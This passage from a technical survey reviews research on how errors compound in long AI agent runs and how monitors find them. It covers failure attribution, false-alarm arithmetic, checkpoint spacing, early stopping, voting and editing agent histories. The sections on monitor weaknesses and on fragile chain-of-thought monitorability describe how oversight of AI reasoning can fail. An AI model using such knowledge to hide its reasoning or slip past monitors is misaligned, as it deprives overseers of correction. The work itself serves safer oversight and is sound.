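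A falling success rate could come from having more stages, from harder stages or from the effects of earlier work. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate them. Researchers would divide a long task into stages that they can check, start the same agent at each stage from a correct state, and measure its chance of success there, qᵢ. If the stages form a single path, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

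P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

They would then let the agent do the whole task without resets, measure how often it succeeds and compute the horizon residual:

residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

Peng and colleagues give the example of four software repairs. If an agent completes each one 80% of the time from a correct starting point, it should complete all four 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. An observed rate of 41% gives a residual of zero, because multiplying the four success rates fully accounts for the decline. An observed rate of 10% gives a residual of 1.41, so something about the full run lowers success to about a quarter of the expected rate. A negative residual would suggest that the agent recovers from errors or learns from earlier stages.

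Testing the agent on each stage from a correct starting point would help to decide between the two readings of METR's data. If later stages are inherently harder, the agent will do worse on them even from a correct starting point, and the prediction based on these tests will already include the decline. If the agent's own earlier work is the problem, it will do well from the correct starting points but badly in the full run.

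The predicted rate of whole-task success has to be calculated separately for each task and then averaged. If an agent completes every stage of half the tasks but only 60% of the stages in the other half, its average stage success rate is 80%, which suggests a success rate of 0.8⁴ = 41% on four-stage tasks. The correct prediction is the average of 100% and 0.6⁴ = 13%, or about 56%. An observed rate of 41% would therefore match the first prediction despite being well below the correct one.

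Peng and colleagues discuss two software benchmarks that cover parts of this test. ChainSWE presents related bugs in sequence. Agents fixed 58.9% of them when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they started from code they had already changed. Since both figures are per bug, having more bugs to fix can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that agents' earlier work makes their later work harder. The cause may be the changed code, though, in which case a fresh agent given the same code might do just as badly.

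In the same benchmark, 318 of 663 later failures were on bugs that the same system had fixed when it started from correct code. Some of these failures are due to chance, because an agent that fixes a bug half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in the next. Repeating both conditions several times would show how many are due to chance.

The gap was larger on the other benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Agents completed about 80% or more of its milestones when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Ordinary compounding could account for much of the difference, but nobody has checked this by multiplying the separate rates along each chain of dependent milestones.

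Correct starting points can also make the separate stages too easy. A checkpoint may reveal how to divide up the problem or where the bug is, which would inflate the residual. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the comparison with different stages and checkpoints, and treating the result as robust only if its sign stays the same. They found no study that had carried out the full procedure.

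## What the evidence implies for monitoring long trajectories

When a run of several hundred steps fails, someone has to find the step to fix. A monitor is a person or model that reads the trace of a run and looks for mistakes. The hazard describes where errors arise, but a monitor may find them much more easily at some positions than at others.

### Judging steps and finding the first error

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as monitors of tool-using agents. They collected 1,000 trajectories on tasks ranging from web research to customer service, and experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps were reasonable but achieved little. After a wrong step, the experts also marked as wrong every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two experts labelled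 each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

The best monitor, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with thinking on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy in locating the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

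Some of that difference is arithmetic. To identify the first error correctly, a monitor must not flag any step before it. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 3% of correct steps at every position. It clears 86% of faultless 5-step trajectories but only 54% of faultless 20-step ones, although its accuracy on single steps is 97% in both. The labelling rule widens the gap. Suppose the first error is at step 8 of 20, and every later step counts as wrong because it depends on that error. A monitor that flags everything from step 10 onwards labels 18 of the 20 steps correctly but misses the first error. The arithmetic can't explain the fall in single-step accuracy, so the monitors did judge steps less well in long trajectories, perhaps because those tasks were harder.

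*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined the position of the error instead of the length of the trace. GPT-4o inserted mistakes into correct solutions to questions about images, and 12 models acted as monitors. In one task, they scored every step of a finished solution. In another, they saw only the steps so far and had to tell a right next step from a wrong one, as a model must when it searches for a path to the answer. The search task was harder when the error came later. Performance at scoring finished solutions depended less on position, and some models did better on later errors.

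A monitor that reads a finished solution can use the steps after an error as evidence, and in this test it also saw the final answer. A monitor that watches a run live has neither, so rereading the run after it ends may be worthwhile. However, the results cover only errors at steps 2 to 10, and GPT-4o's large lead on the search task may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the mistakes.

### Errors that become visible later

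A mistake can look reasonable until its consequences appear. Suppose a customer asks for a flight on "5/6", meaning 6 May, and at step 4 the agent reads this as 5 June. The search, price comparison and reservation all fit that date, so nothing looks wrong until step 30, when the flight clashes with the customer's hotel booking. A monitor that reads forwards and stops at the first inconsistency will report step 30 instead of step 4.

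The method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* uses later steps to judge earlier ones. A language model checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it, then whether it can support the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that part of the chain into smaller steps and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency disappears, and picks the most likely source.

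The table compares this method with GoV, which only checks forwards. Each cell gives GoV's result first.

| Model used as monitor | First errors found, arithmetic | First errors found, medicine | Correct medical traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 68% | 28% → 40% | 82% → 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% → 77% | 29% → 38% | 80% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% → 81% | 34% → 42% | 59% → 49% |
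| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% → 71% | 12% → 27% | 88% → 87% |

The gains on arithmetic are small. On medical reasoning they are larger, but three of the four models also rejected 8 to 11 percentage points more of the correct traces, so part of the gain may come from flagging more traces overall. The result for Llama-3.3-70B is the best evidence for the method because the model found more than twice as many errors with hardly any extra false alarms.

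The same model also checked sums of increasing depth. The new method was one percentage point worse than GoV on the shallowest sums and ten points better on the deepest (57% compared with 47%). We would expect this if an error and its first visible sign are further apart in longer chains, although GoV's lower accuracy on deep sums also left more room for improvement.

### Naming the step that made an agent fail

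For agents, the usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this task, Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

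GPT-4o did best when it read the logs one step at a time, but it still named the decisive step only 14.2% of the time on average, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero. Exact matches are hard on long logs, so Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting any answer within five steps of the label. The best score on the longer set of logs was then 43%. Luck could account for much of that score, because logs in that set average 29 steps and an 11-step window covers more than a third of that length.

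Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) traces dependencies between steps, and when it misses the labelled step, it usually picks one nearby. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter, DuoTrace, on successful runs. It passes only the most unusual 20% of steps and their neighbours to the monitor. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models directly to attribute failures.

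| Method | Short logs (up to 10 steps) | Longer logs (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule (always the first or always the last step) | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| *FALAT* | 46% | 29% |
| CORRECT, an earlier method, with DuoTrace | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |

The scores for the last three models on longer logs come from only 28 logs, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is a single log. The gap between short and longer logs is more informative because it appears for every method in the table.

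DuoTrace raised step accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across six methods, and GPT-5's score rose from 16.3% to 29.9%. This suggests that longer logs are harder to monitor, but the gain may also come from the filter revealing which steps look suspicious. Giving the monitor the complete log with those steps marked would separate the two effects.

A monitor's internal activations may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models as they processed the logs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. But the classifier was trained on labelled logs and the model wasn't, so some of the classifier's advantage may come from having learned where in a log the decisive step tends to be labelled.

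Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. In three groups of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had simply given up, and by convention the label goes to the point where they stopped. When they replayed 596 failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that only 11% contained a step that put the goal out of reach. On those failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a monitor beats the best fixed rule. For agents that give up, checking whether the task is finished is probably more useful than searching for a faulty step.

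Inserted errors give monitors another shortcut. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark in which the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Monitors trained on its labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, a classifier that read each turn on its own tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better on inserted errors (66% compared with 48%) and much worse on natural ones (20% compared with 55%). A monitor that does well on inserted errors may therefore do poorly on the mistakes agents make naturally.

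### False alarms in long runs

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, each independently of the others. The chance that a faultless run of n steps gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 10% of faultless 10-step runs, 39% of 50-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs. To flag only 5% of faultless 200-step runs, it would have to flag no more than about one correct step in 3,900, and a threshold that strict will miss more real errors. A threshold that works for short runs therefore can't just be reused for long ones. It's safer to set the threshold using complete, faultless runs of similar length to those being monitored.

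The monitor could instead raise an alarm only after several flags. Requiring five flags would reduce false alarms on 200-step runs to about 5%, but the monitor would miss most isolated errors. This rule would work better for errors that make many later steps look wrong.

False alarms can also cluster, as in the chain where a checker wrongly rejected one statement and then flagged 18 steps in a row. If they came in groups of ten, still averaging two per run, only about 18% of faultless runs would contain a false alarm, but nearly all of those would reach the five-flag threshold. Clustering therefore means that fewer faultless runs are flagged under the single-flag rule, but more are under the five-flag rule.

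When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate per run can make most alarms false. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares an agent's internal activations at each step with those from successful runs, and scores the run by its most unusual step. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of successful runs. At that threshold, a quarter of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail. In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, it would raise about 63 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%, so reducing false alarms matters more than catching the remaining failures.

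Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using the scores to decide which runs a person reviews first. Their monitor ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time, but only 68% after they corrected for transcript length. Length matters partly because a run with more steps is more likely to contain an unusual one by chance. Without this correction, reviewers could spend their time on runs that are merely long.

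### Whether longer chains are easier to monitor

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer something about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. In one kind of test, a researcher adds something to the input, such as a hint, and sees whether the answer changes. The monitor then judges from the chain whether the addition influenced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores this by multiplying the share of influenced chains that the monitor recognises by the share of uninfluenced chains that it clears. A monitor that recognises 90% of the influenced chains and clears 80% of the uninfluenced ones scores 0.72.

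Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released a broad set of such tests in December 2025 and found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). This is compatible with the falling scores on long trajectories. A longer chain has more room for a sentence that mentions the hint, and one such sentence can be enough to reveal the hint's influence. But to locate an error, a monitor has to pick one step out of many, and every extra step is another chance to pick the wrong one.

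Length itself may not make chains easier to monitor. What a model leaves out seems to matter more than how much it writes. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains than the corresponding Gemma model but was about as easy to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports lower monitorability after training with longer responses and on harder tasks. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), models trained to write shorter chains mostly stayed monitorable. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much the chains had shrunk from the original model's, not on their absolute length. A model could write longer chains than another and still be much harder to monitor.

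The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect useful information in long chains. Within a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return to the early layers only as written text, which the model reads when it produces the next token. If a calculation has more successive stages than the network has layers, the model must therefore write some intermediate results in the chain of thought, where a monitor can check them for errors.

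The argument doesn't guarantee that the text is understandable to people or contains all the relevant reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers build and train models. More reinforcement learning could make chains less readable, and rewards for short or well-presented chains could make them less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Some newer architectures can also let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability regularly and consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

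### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Suppose a reviewer can check only 20 steps of each 100-step run and recognises any error in a step they check. A uniform plan gives every step a 20% chance of being checked. An early-weighted plan gives each of the first 50 steps a 30% chance and each of the last 50 a 10% chance, and a late-weighted plan reverses these chances. The table shows how many first errors each plan would catch in 1,000 runs.

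| Hazard per step (first half, second half) | Early-weighted | Uniform | Late-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2% | 214 | 173 | 133 |
| 1%, 3% | 166 | 174 | 181 |
| 3%, 1% | 243 | 174 | 104 |
| 0.2%, 0.2% | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| 0.1%, 0.3% | 28 | 36 | 45 |
| 0.3%, 0.1% | 46 | 36 | 27 |

About 87% of runs contain an error in the first three rows and 18% in the last three. When errors are common, early checks catch more even if the hazard is constant, because many runs already contain an error by the second half. Concentrating checks in the second half then gains little, even if the hazard triples halfway through. When errors are rare, most runs reach the second half without one, so the best plan depends almost entirely on whether the hazard rises or falls.

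Nobody has established the shape of the hazard within long runs by current agents, so a plan that does tolerably well under every shape is attractive. For runs that usually contain an error, the early-weighted plan is safest. It catches at most about 16 fewer errors than the best plan in the table, while the late-weighted plan can catch 139 fewer. For runs that are usually clean, uniform checking is safest, because it catches at most 10 fewer than the best plan.

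In these figures, all first errors count as equally harmful. If early errors are more likely to spoil the result, as in Jia and Mu's experiment, there is more reason to check early. The table would also be different for a reviewer who wanted to find every error, not just the first, because runs that have gone wrong may contain many more errors in their later steps. The table doesn't apply to checks of accumulated work, such as running all of a program's tests, because these can also catch earlier mistakes. The best spacing for these checks depends on how much effort it takes to redo work.

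A reviewer who concentrates on early steps can still read them after the run ends, when later steps may have exposed a mistake that looked reasonable at first. But waiting is too risky for actions the agent can't undo. Fan and colleagues give the examples of sending a mistaken email and deleting an essential file. A monitor should check such actions before the agent carries them out, wherever they occur in the run.

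## What the evidence implies for budgets, restarts and checkpoints

The best way to handle a run after a monitor flags an error depends on why runs fail. So does the best way to set a token budget or divide up a long task beforehand.

| Option | Works best when | Does little good when |
|---|---|---|
| Let the chain run on | The hazard is flat or falling, or the model repairs more errors than it makes | The chain is stuck or repeating itself |
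| Stop it early | Further steps spoil more right answers than they repair | The model hasn't worked out an answer yet |
| Restart it | Errors lead to more errors | The task is beyond the model |
| Sample several short chains and vote | Wrong answers differ between attempts | Most attempts make the same mistake |
| Split the task | The hazard rises with the length of a run | Nobody knows the right steps in advance |
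| Clean the context | Old mistakes in the text mislead the model | The mistakes have changed something outside the text |

### When a fresh start helps

Suppose self-conditioning raises a model's error rate from 2% per step to 10% once its context contains a mistake. An agent has just made a mistake, with 20 steps to go. If it corrects the mistake but leaves it in the context, it has a 12% chance of finishing those steps without another error. If it restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the mistake, the chance is 67%. But if the task is hard and the model errs on 10% of steps whatever its context contains, the chance is 12% either way.

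The benefit of restarting depends on how a model's failures are spread across tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, and a check can recognise success, four attempts will solve 94% of the tasks. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, four attempts will still solve only 50%. In METR's repeated runs, models mostly either succeeded every time or failed every time on a given task, which suggests that restarts help less than a model's average success rate would imply.

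An operator also needs some sign that a run is going badly before restarting it. If the operator restarts runs at random, each new run has the same chance of success as the one it replaces.

### How far apart to place checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent has checked and can return to. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1% per step and each check costs as much as two steps. If errors show up at once, for example as a failed command, each one wastes about half an interval of work. With T steps between checks, the waste per step is roughly

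2/T + 0.01 × T/2

Checking more often increases the first term and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest at T = √(2 × 2 × 100) = 20 steps. Engineers use the same square-root rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state.

Many errors stay hidden until someone checks for them. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined 1,074 runs that agents had declared finished. In 393 of them, a value was wrong even though the agent had received a message confirming it. If an error is found only at the next check, all the work in that interval is wasted, so the best spacing falls to about 13 steps. The table shows the extra work in each case, including repeated failures.

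| Steps between checks | Errors show at once | Errors show only at the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 33% |
| 20 | 21% | 34% |
| 50 | 35% | 72% |
| 100 | 75% | 179% |

Overhead changes little when checkpoints are between 10 and 20 steps apart, so a rough estimate of the hazard is enough. The best interval also changes proportionally less than the hazard. For hidden errors, a hazard of 4% would shorten the best interval from 13 steps to 6, and a hazard of 0.25% would lengthen it to 27.

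If the hazard rises because the context is filling up, the agent can start each interval in a fresh context. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step. By step 101 it is 11%, and even with checks at the best spacing, about every three steps, the work takes 2.4 times as much compute as it would without errors or checks. Resetting the context every nine steps would keep that figure at about 1.4 throughout, if the saved state contains everything the agent needs and the reset takes no compute.

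The dispute over the shape of the hazard matters more for deciding whether to reset a run than for deciding how to space checks. The hazard, measured across all runs that are still clean, is the chance that a run of unknown difficulty goes wrong at the next step, so it can be used to schedule checks whatever causes the errors. A reset helps only if the accumulated context causes the errors, rather than the later steps being harder.

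Imperfect checks limit how much any checkpoint spacing can help. Suppose each check catches 80% of errors, and any error it misses stays in the saved state permanently. With checks every 13 steps, about 35% of 500-step runs end without an error. Checking every five steps raises this only to 36%, because the agent makes errors at the same rate and the check misses the same share of them. Adding a second, independent check that also catches 80% would raise the share of error-free runs to 81%. Keeping older checkpoints also helps, since a later check may expose an earlier mistake.

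False alarms are less of a problem here than when a person has to review each one. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of good intervals, the agent does about 11% more work.

### Stopping a chain early

Stopping improves accuracy only if a model's current answer is more likely to be right than the one it would give after more reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that a forecast of whether the final answer will be right isn't enough to determine this. Two chains may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but if the first chain's current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the second's has a 25% chance, stopping helps the first and hurts the second.

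They measured both probabilities on MATH-500 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, interrupting chains every 512 tokens to ask for an answer. From each of the 379 points where the model had a correct answer, they let it continue four times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. Most of the losses came from a few problems.

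Late reasoning rarely turns a right answer wrong, and it also corrects wrong ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, answers within the chains still running improved by 8.5 points, but accuracy among running chains fell by 8.3 points because chains that were already right kept finishing and leaving the group.

A perfect stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% with the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% with a 7B model, while saving 39% of the tokens. The main benefit of early stopping is that it uses fewer tokens, but even that saving is hard to get without losing accuracy. None of the 44 practical versions that Zhou and colleagues tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

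One of their experiments shows how a stopping rule can go wrong. They inserted a sentence that gave a wrong number as the answer. An answer requested immediately afterwards was right only 32% of the time, but when the model continued reasoning, its final answer was right 94% of the time, almost as often as without the false hint. A rule based only on the current answer could stop the chain before the model corrected the mistake.

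Many stopping rules use the model's confidence instead. DEER asks for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops once the model gives that answer a high enough probability. CoDE-Stop, which Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, also gives up on chains that seem to be getting nowhere. It counts a step as unstable if

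2 × current confidence − previous confidence < 0.55

A step counts as unstable if confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.6, but not if it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Each unstable step adds to a score, and the chain stops when the score reaches a limit. Early unstable steps add more because confidence separates right chains from wrong ones better near the start. Later, models become more confident even when they are wrong.

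The table gives averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks. Token counts include the trial answers.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Full reasoning | 78.4% | 8,344 |
| Qwen3-4B | DEER | 77.4% | 6,294 |
| Qwen3-4B | CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | Full reasoning | 83.3% | 7,532 |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 79.6% | 4,684 |
| Qwen3-14B | CoDE-Stop | 78.1% | 4,287 |

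CoDE-Stop saved 29% of the tokens on the smaller model with a loss of 1.5 points, and 43% on the larger one with a loss of 5.2 points. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a different kind of rule, which in many settings saved 500 to 900 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit of ten methods on five newer models, found larger losses in accuracy. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b got 82.4% right with full reasoning, 77.3% with DEER and 60.1% with CoDE-Stop. Nguyen and colleagues used the methods' default settings, whereas Hosseini and colleagues had adjusted CoDE-Stop's limit to the typical chain length on each benchmark, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. For most methods, the most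 common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also put the possible gain from better stopping much higher than Zhou and colleagues did. Choosing, in hindsight, the smallest budget that gave a right answer beat full reasoning by 6 to 11 points on mathematics and science questions. But some of those questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses probably inflate the figure. Zhou and colleagues' estimate comes from mathematics problems without answer options and is probably closer to what better stopping could achieve.

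### Regenerating the end of a chain

Operators can also use partial restarts to judge which answers to trust. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each finished chain after 75% of its tokens and had the model regenerate the rest. All five models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones on all four benchmarks. On olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

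They use this difference to weight a vote. In the most strongly weighted version, an answer that appears both before and after the cut gets one vote, and an answer that appears only once gets an eighth of a vote. Suppose three of five chains answer 18 before the cut and the other two answer 24. If the first three switch to three other answers after it and the other two repeat 24, then 24 wins by 2 votes to 0.375, although 18 had the original majority.

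If only one wrong answer is possible, ordinary voting over many chains picks the right answer when more than half the chains are right. Weighted voting needs only a share above

w / (r + w)

where r and w are the rates at which right and wrong answers recur. At 66% and 22%, the threshold is about 25%.

Weighted voting typically matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens, and in the best case with 21 times fewer. The savings depend on the target accuracy, because ordinary voting needs many chains for its last small gains. On the science questions, weighted voting needed about two-thirds as many tokens as ordinary voting to get three-quarters of the gain from voting. It offers little when single attempts are already nearly as accurate as a vote, and on one such benchmark it used more tokens than ordinary voting.

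Moving the cut shows what an earlier restart does. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME.

| Share of chain kept | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
| 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% |
| 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% |

Cutting the chain earlier lets the model escape more of its wrong answers but also loses more right ones. Regeneration alone did not consistently improve accuracy, as we would expect when the model restarts every chain, good or bad. The benefit comes from comparing the two answers. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and it requires a visible chain that the user can cut and continue, which many closed models don't provide.

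### A million steps without an error

Voting also works on a much smaller scale. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1-mini solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, and it made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model wrote the next move and the resulting position.

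For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three identical answers settle the move at once, but after one dissenting vote the winner needs four. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a faultless run.

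| Lead required (k) | Faultless million-step run, p = 99% | Faultless million-step run, p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was roughly one in 1,000, so Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes (k = 3). The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the model is 99% accurate on each step, a 95% chance of finishing without an error requires a lead of three votes for 1,000 steps and four for a million. Total compute is therefore proportional to the number of steps times the logarithm of that number.

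Giving each call more steps is far more expensive, because two samples rarely agree on a long sequence unless both are free of errors. With m steps per call and per-step accuracy p, the cost is multiplied by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 99%, the multiplier is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

Voting fails if the model is more likely to choose a particular wrong move than the right one, and one such failure would spoil the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and sampling again, in effect restarting a single step. Errors were much more common in answers longer than about 700 tokens. Even so, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

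The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed earlier on taller towers when it wrote out the whole solution. The models differ, but this suggests the problem was writing a long solution in a single response, since the moves don't get harder.

The method depends on knowing the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the position of the discs contains everything the next call needs. A short program could solve the same puzzle, so the result matters as a demonstration of error correction. In a software project, nobody can list a million correct steps beforehand, and a short summary may omit something that a later step needs. Two reasonable edits to a program may also differ in wording, so voting would require a way to recognise equivalent answers. Combining the parts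 can also introduce errors, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the quantum task.

### Deleting past mistakes

Removing old turns helped in the running-sum task. But an agent's mistakes can also change files, databases or bookings, and deleting those turns doesn't undo the changes. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the state of the outside world.

In the first experiment, agents filled in plans, for example by choosing a meal for each slot in a week. The team froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one. They kept the wrong value in the plan and changed only the history. The table shows the share of the next few unfinished or incorrect slots that ended up right.

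| Change to the history | Slots right at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| A note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| A note describing the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| The wrong action rewritten as the correct one | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value. Presenting it in a note as something still to fix helped, but presenting it as work already done, so that the history looked clean, was worse than leaving the mistake in.

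The truthful note helped partly because it gave the model an answer. About three-quarters of the gain came from the slot named in the note, and a note that pointed out the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. The loss from the rewritten history is harder to explain, because most of it occurred in slots the edit didn't mention. Most continuations also reached their 24-step limit, which may have changed the size of both effects.

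The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues froze runs just after the agent had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was in the database and whether the confirmation message reported success or failure. The same two models completed the task at these rates.

| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
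|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

The models did best when the message matched the database, whether it reported success or failure. False success messages led them to skip work that still needed doing, and false failure messages could lead them to repeat work already done. In tasks where the original action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. For six of the eight models tested, the advantage of a success message over a failure message was clearly larger when the change was in the database than when it was not. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in detail as well as in whether they were true.

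These experiments tested single edits rather than the software that summarises an agent's history, but they imply that deleting a mistake from that history is safe only if the mistake had no effects or the agent has undone them. A checkpoint must therefore save the files and databases along with the transcript, and a rollback must restore them together. If the agent can't undo an action, such as sending an email, its history should keep the action and include a clear note of what remains to be put right.
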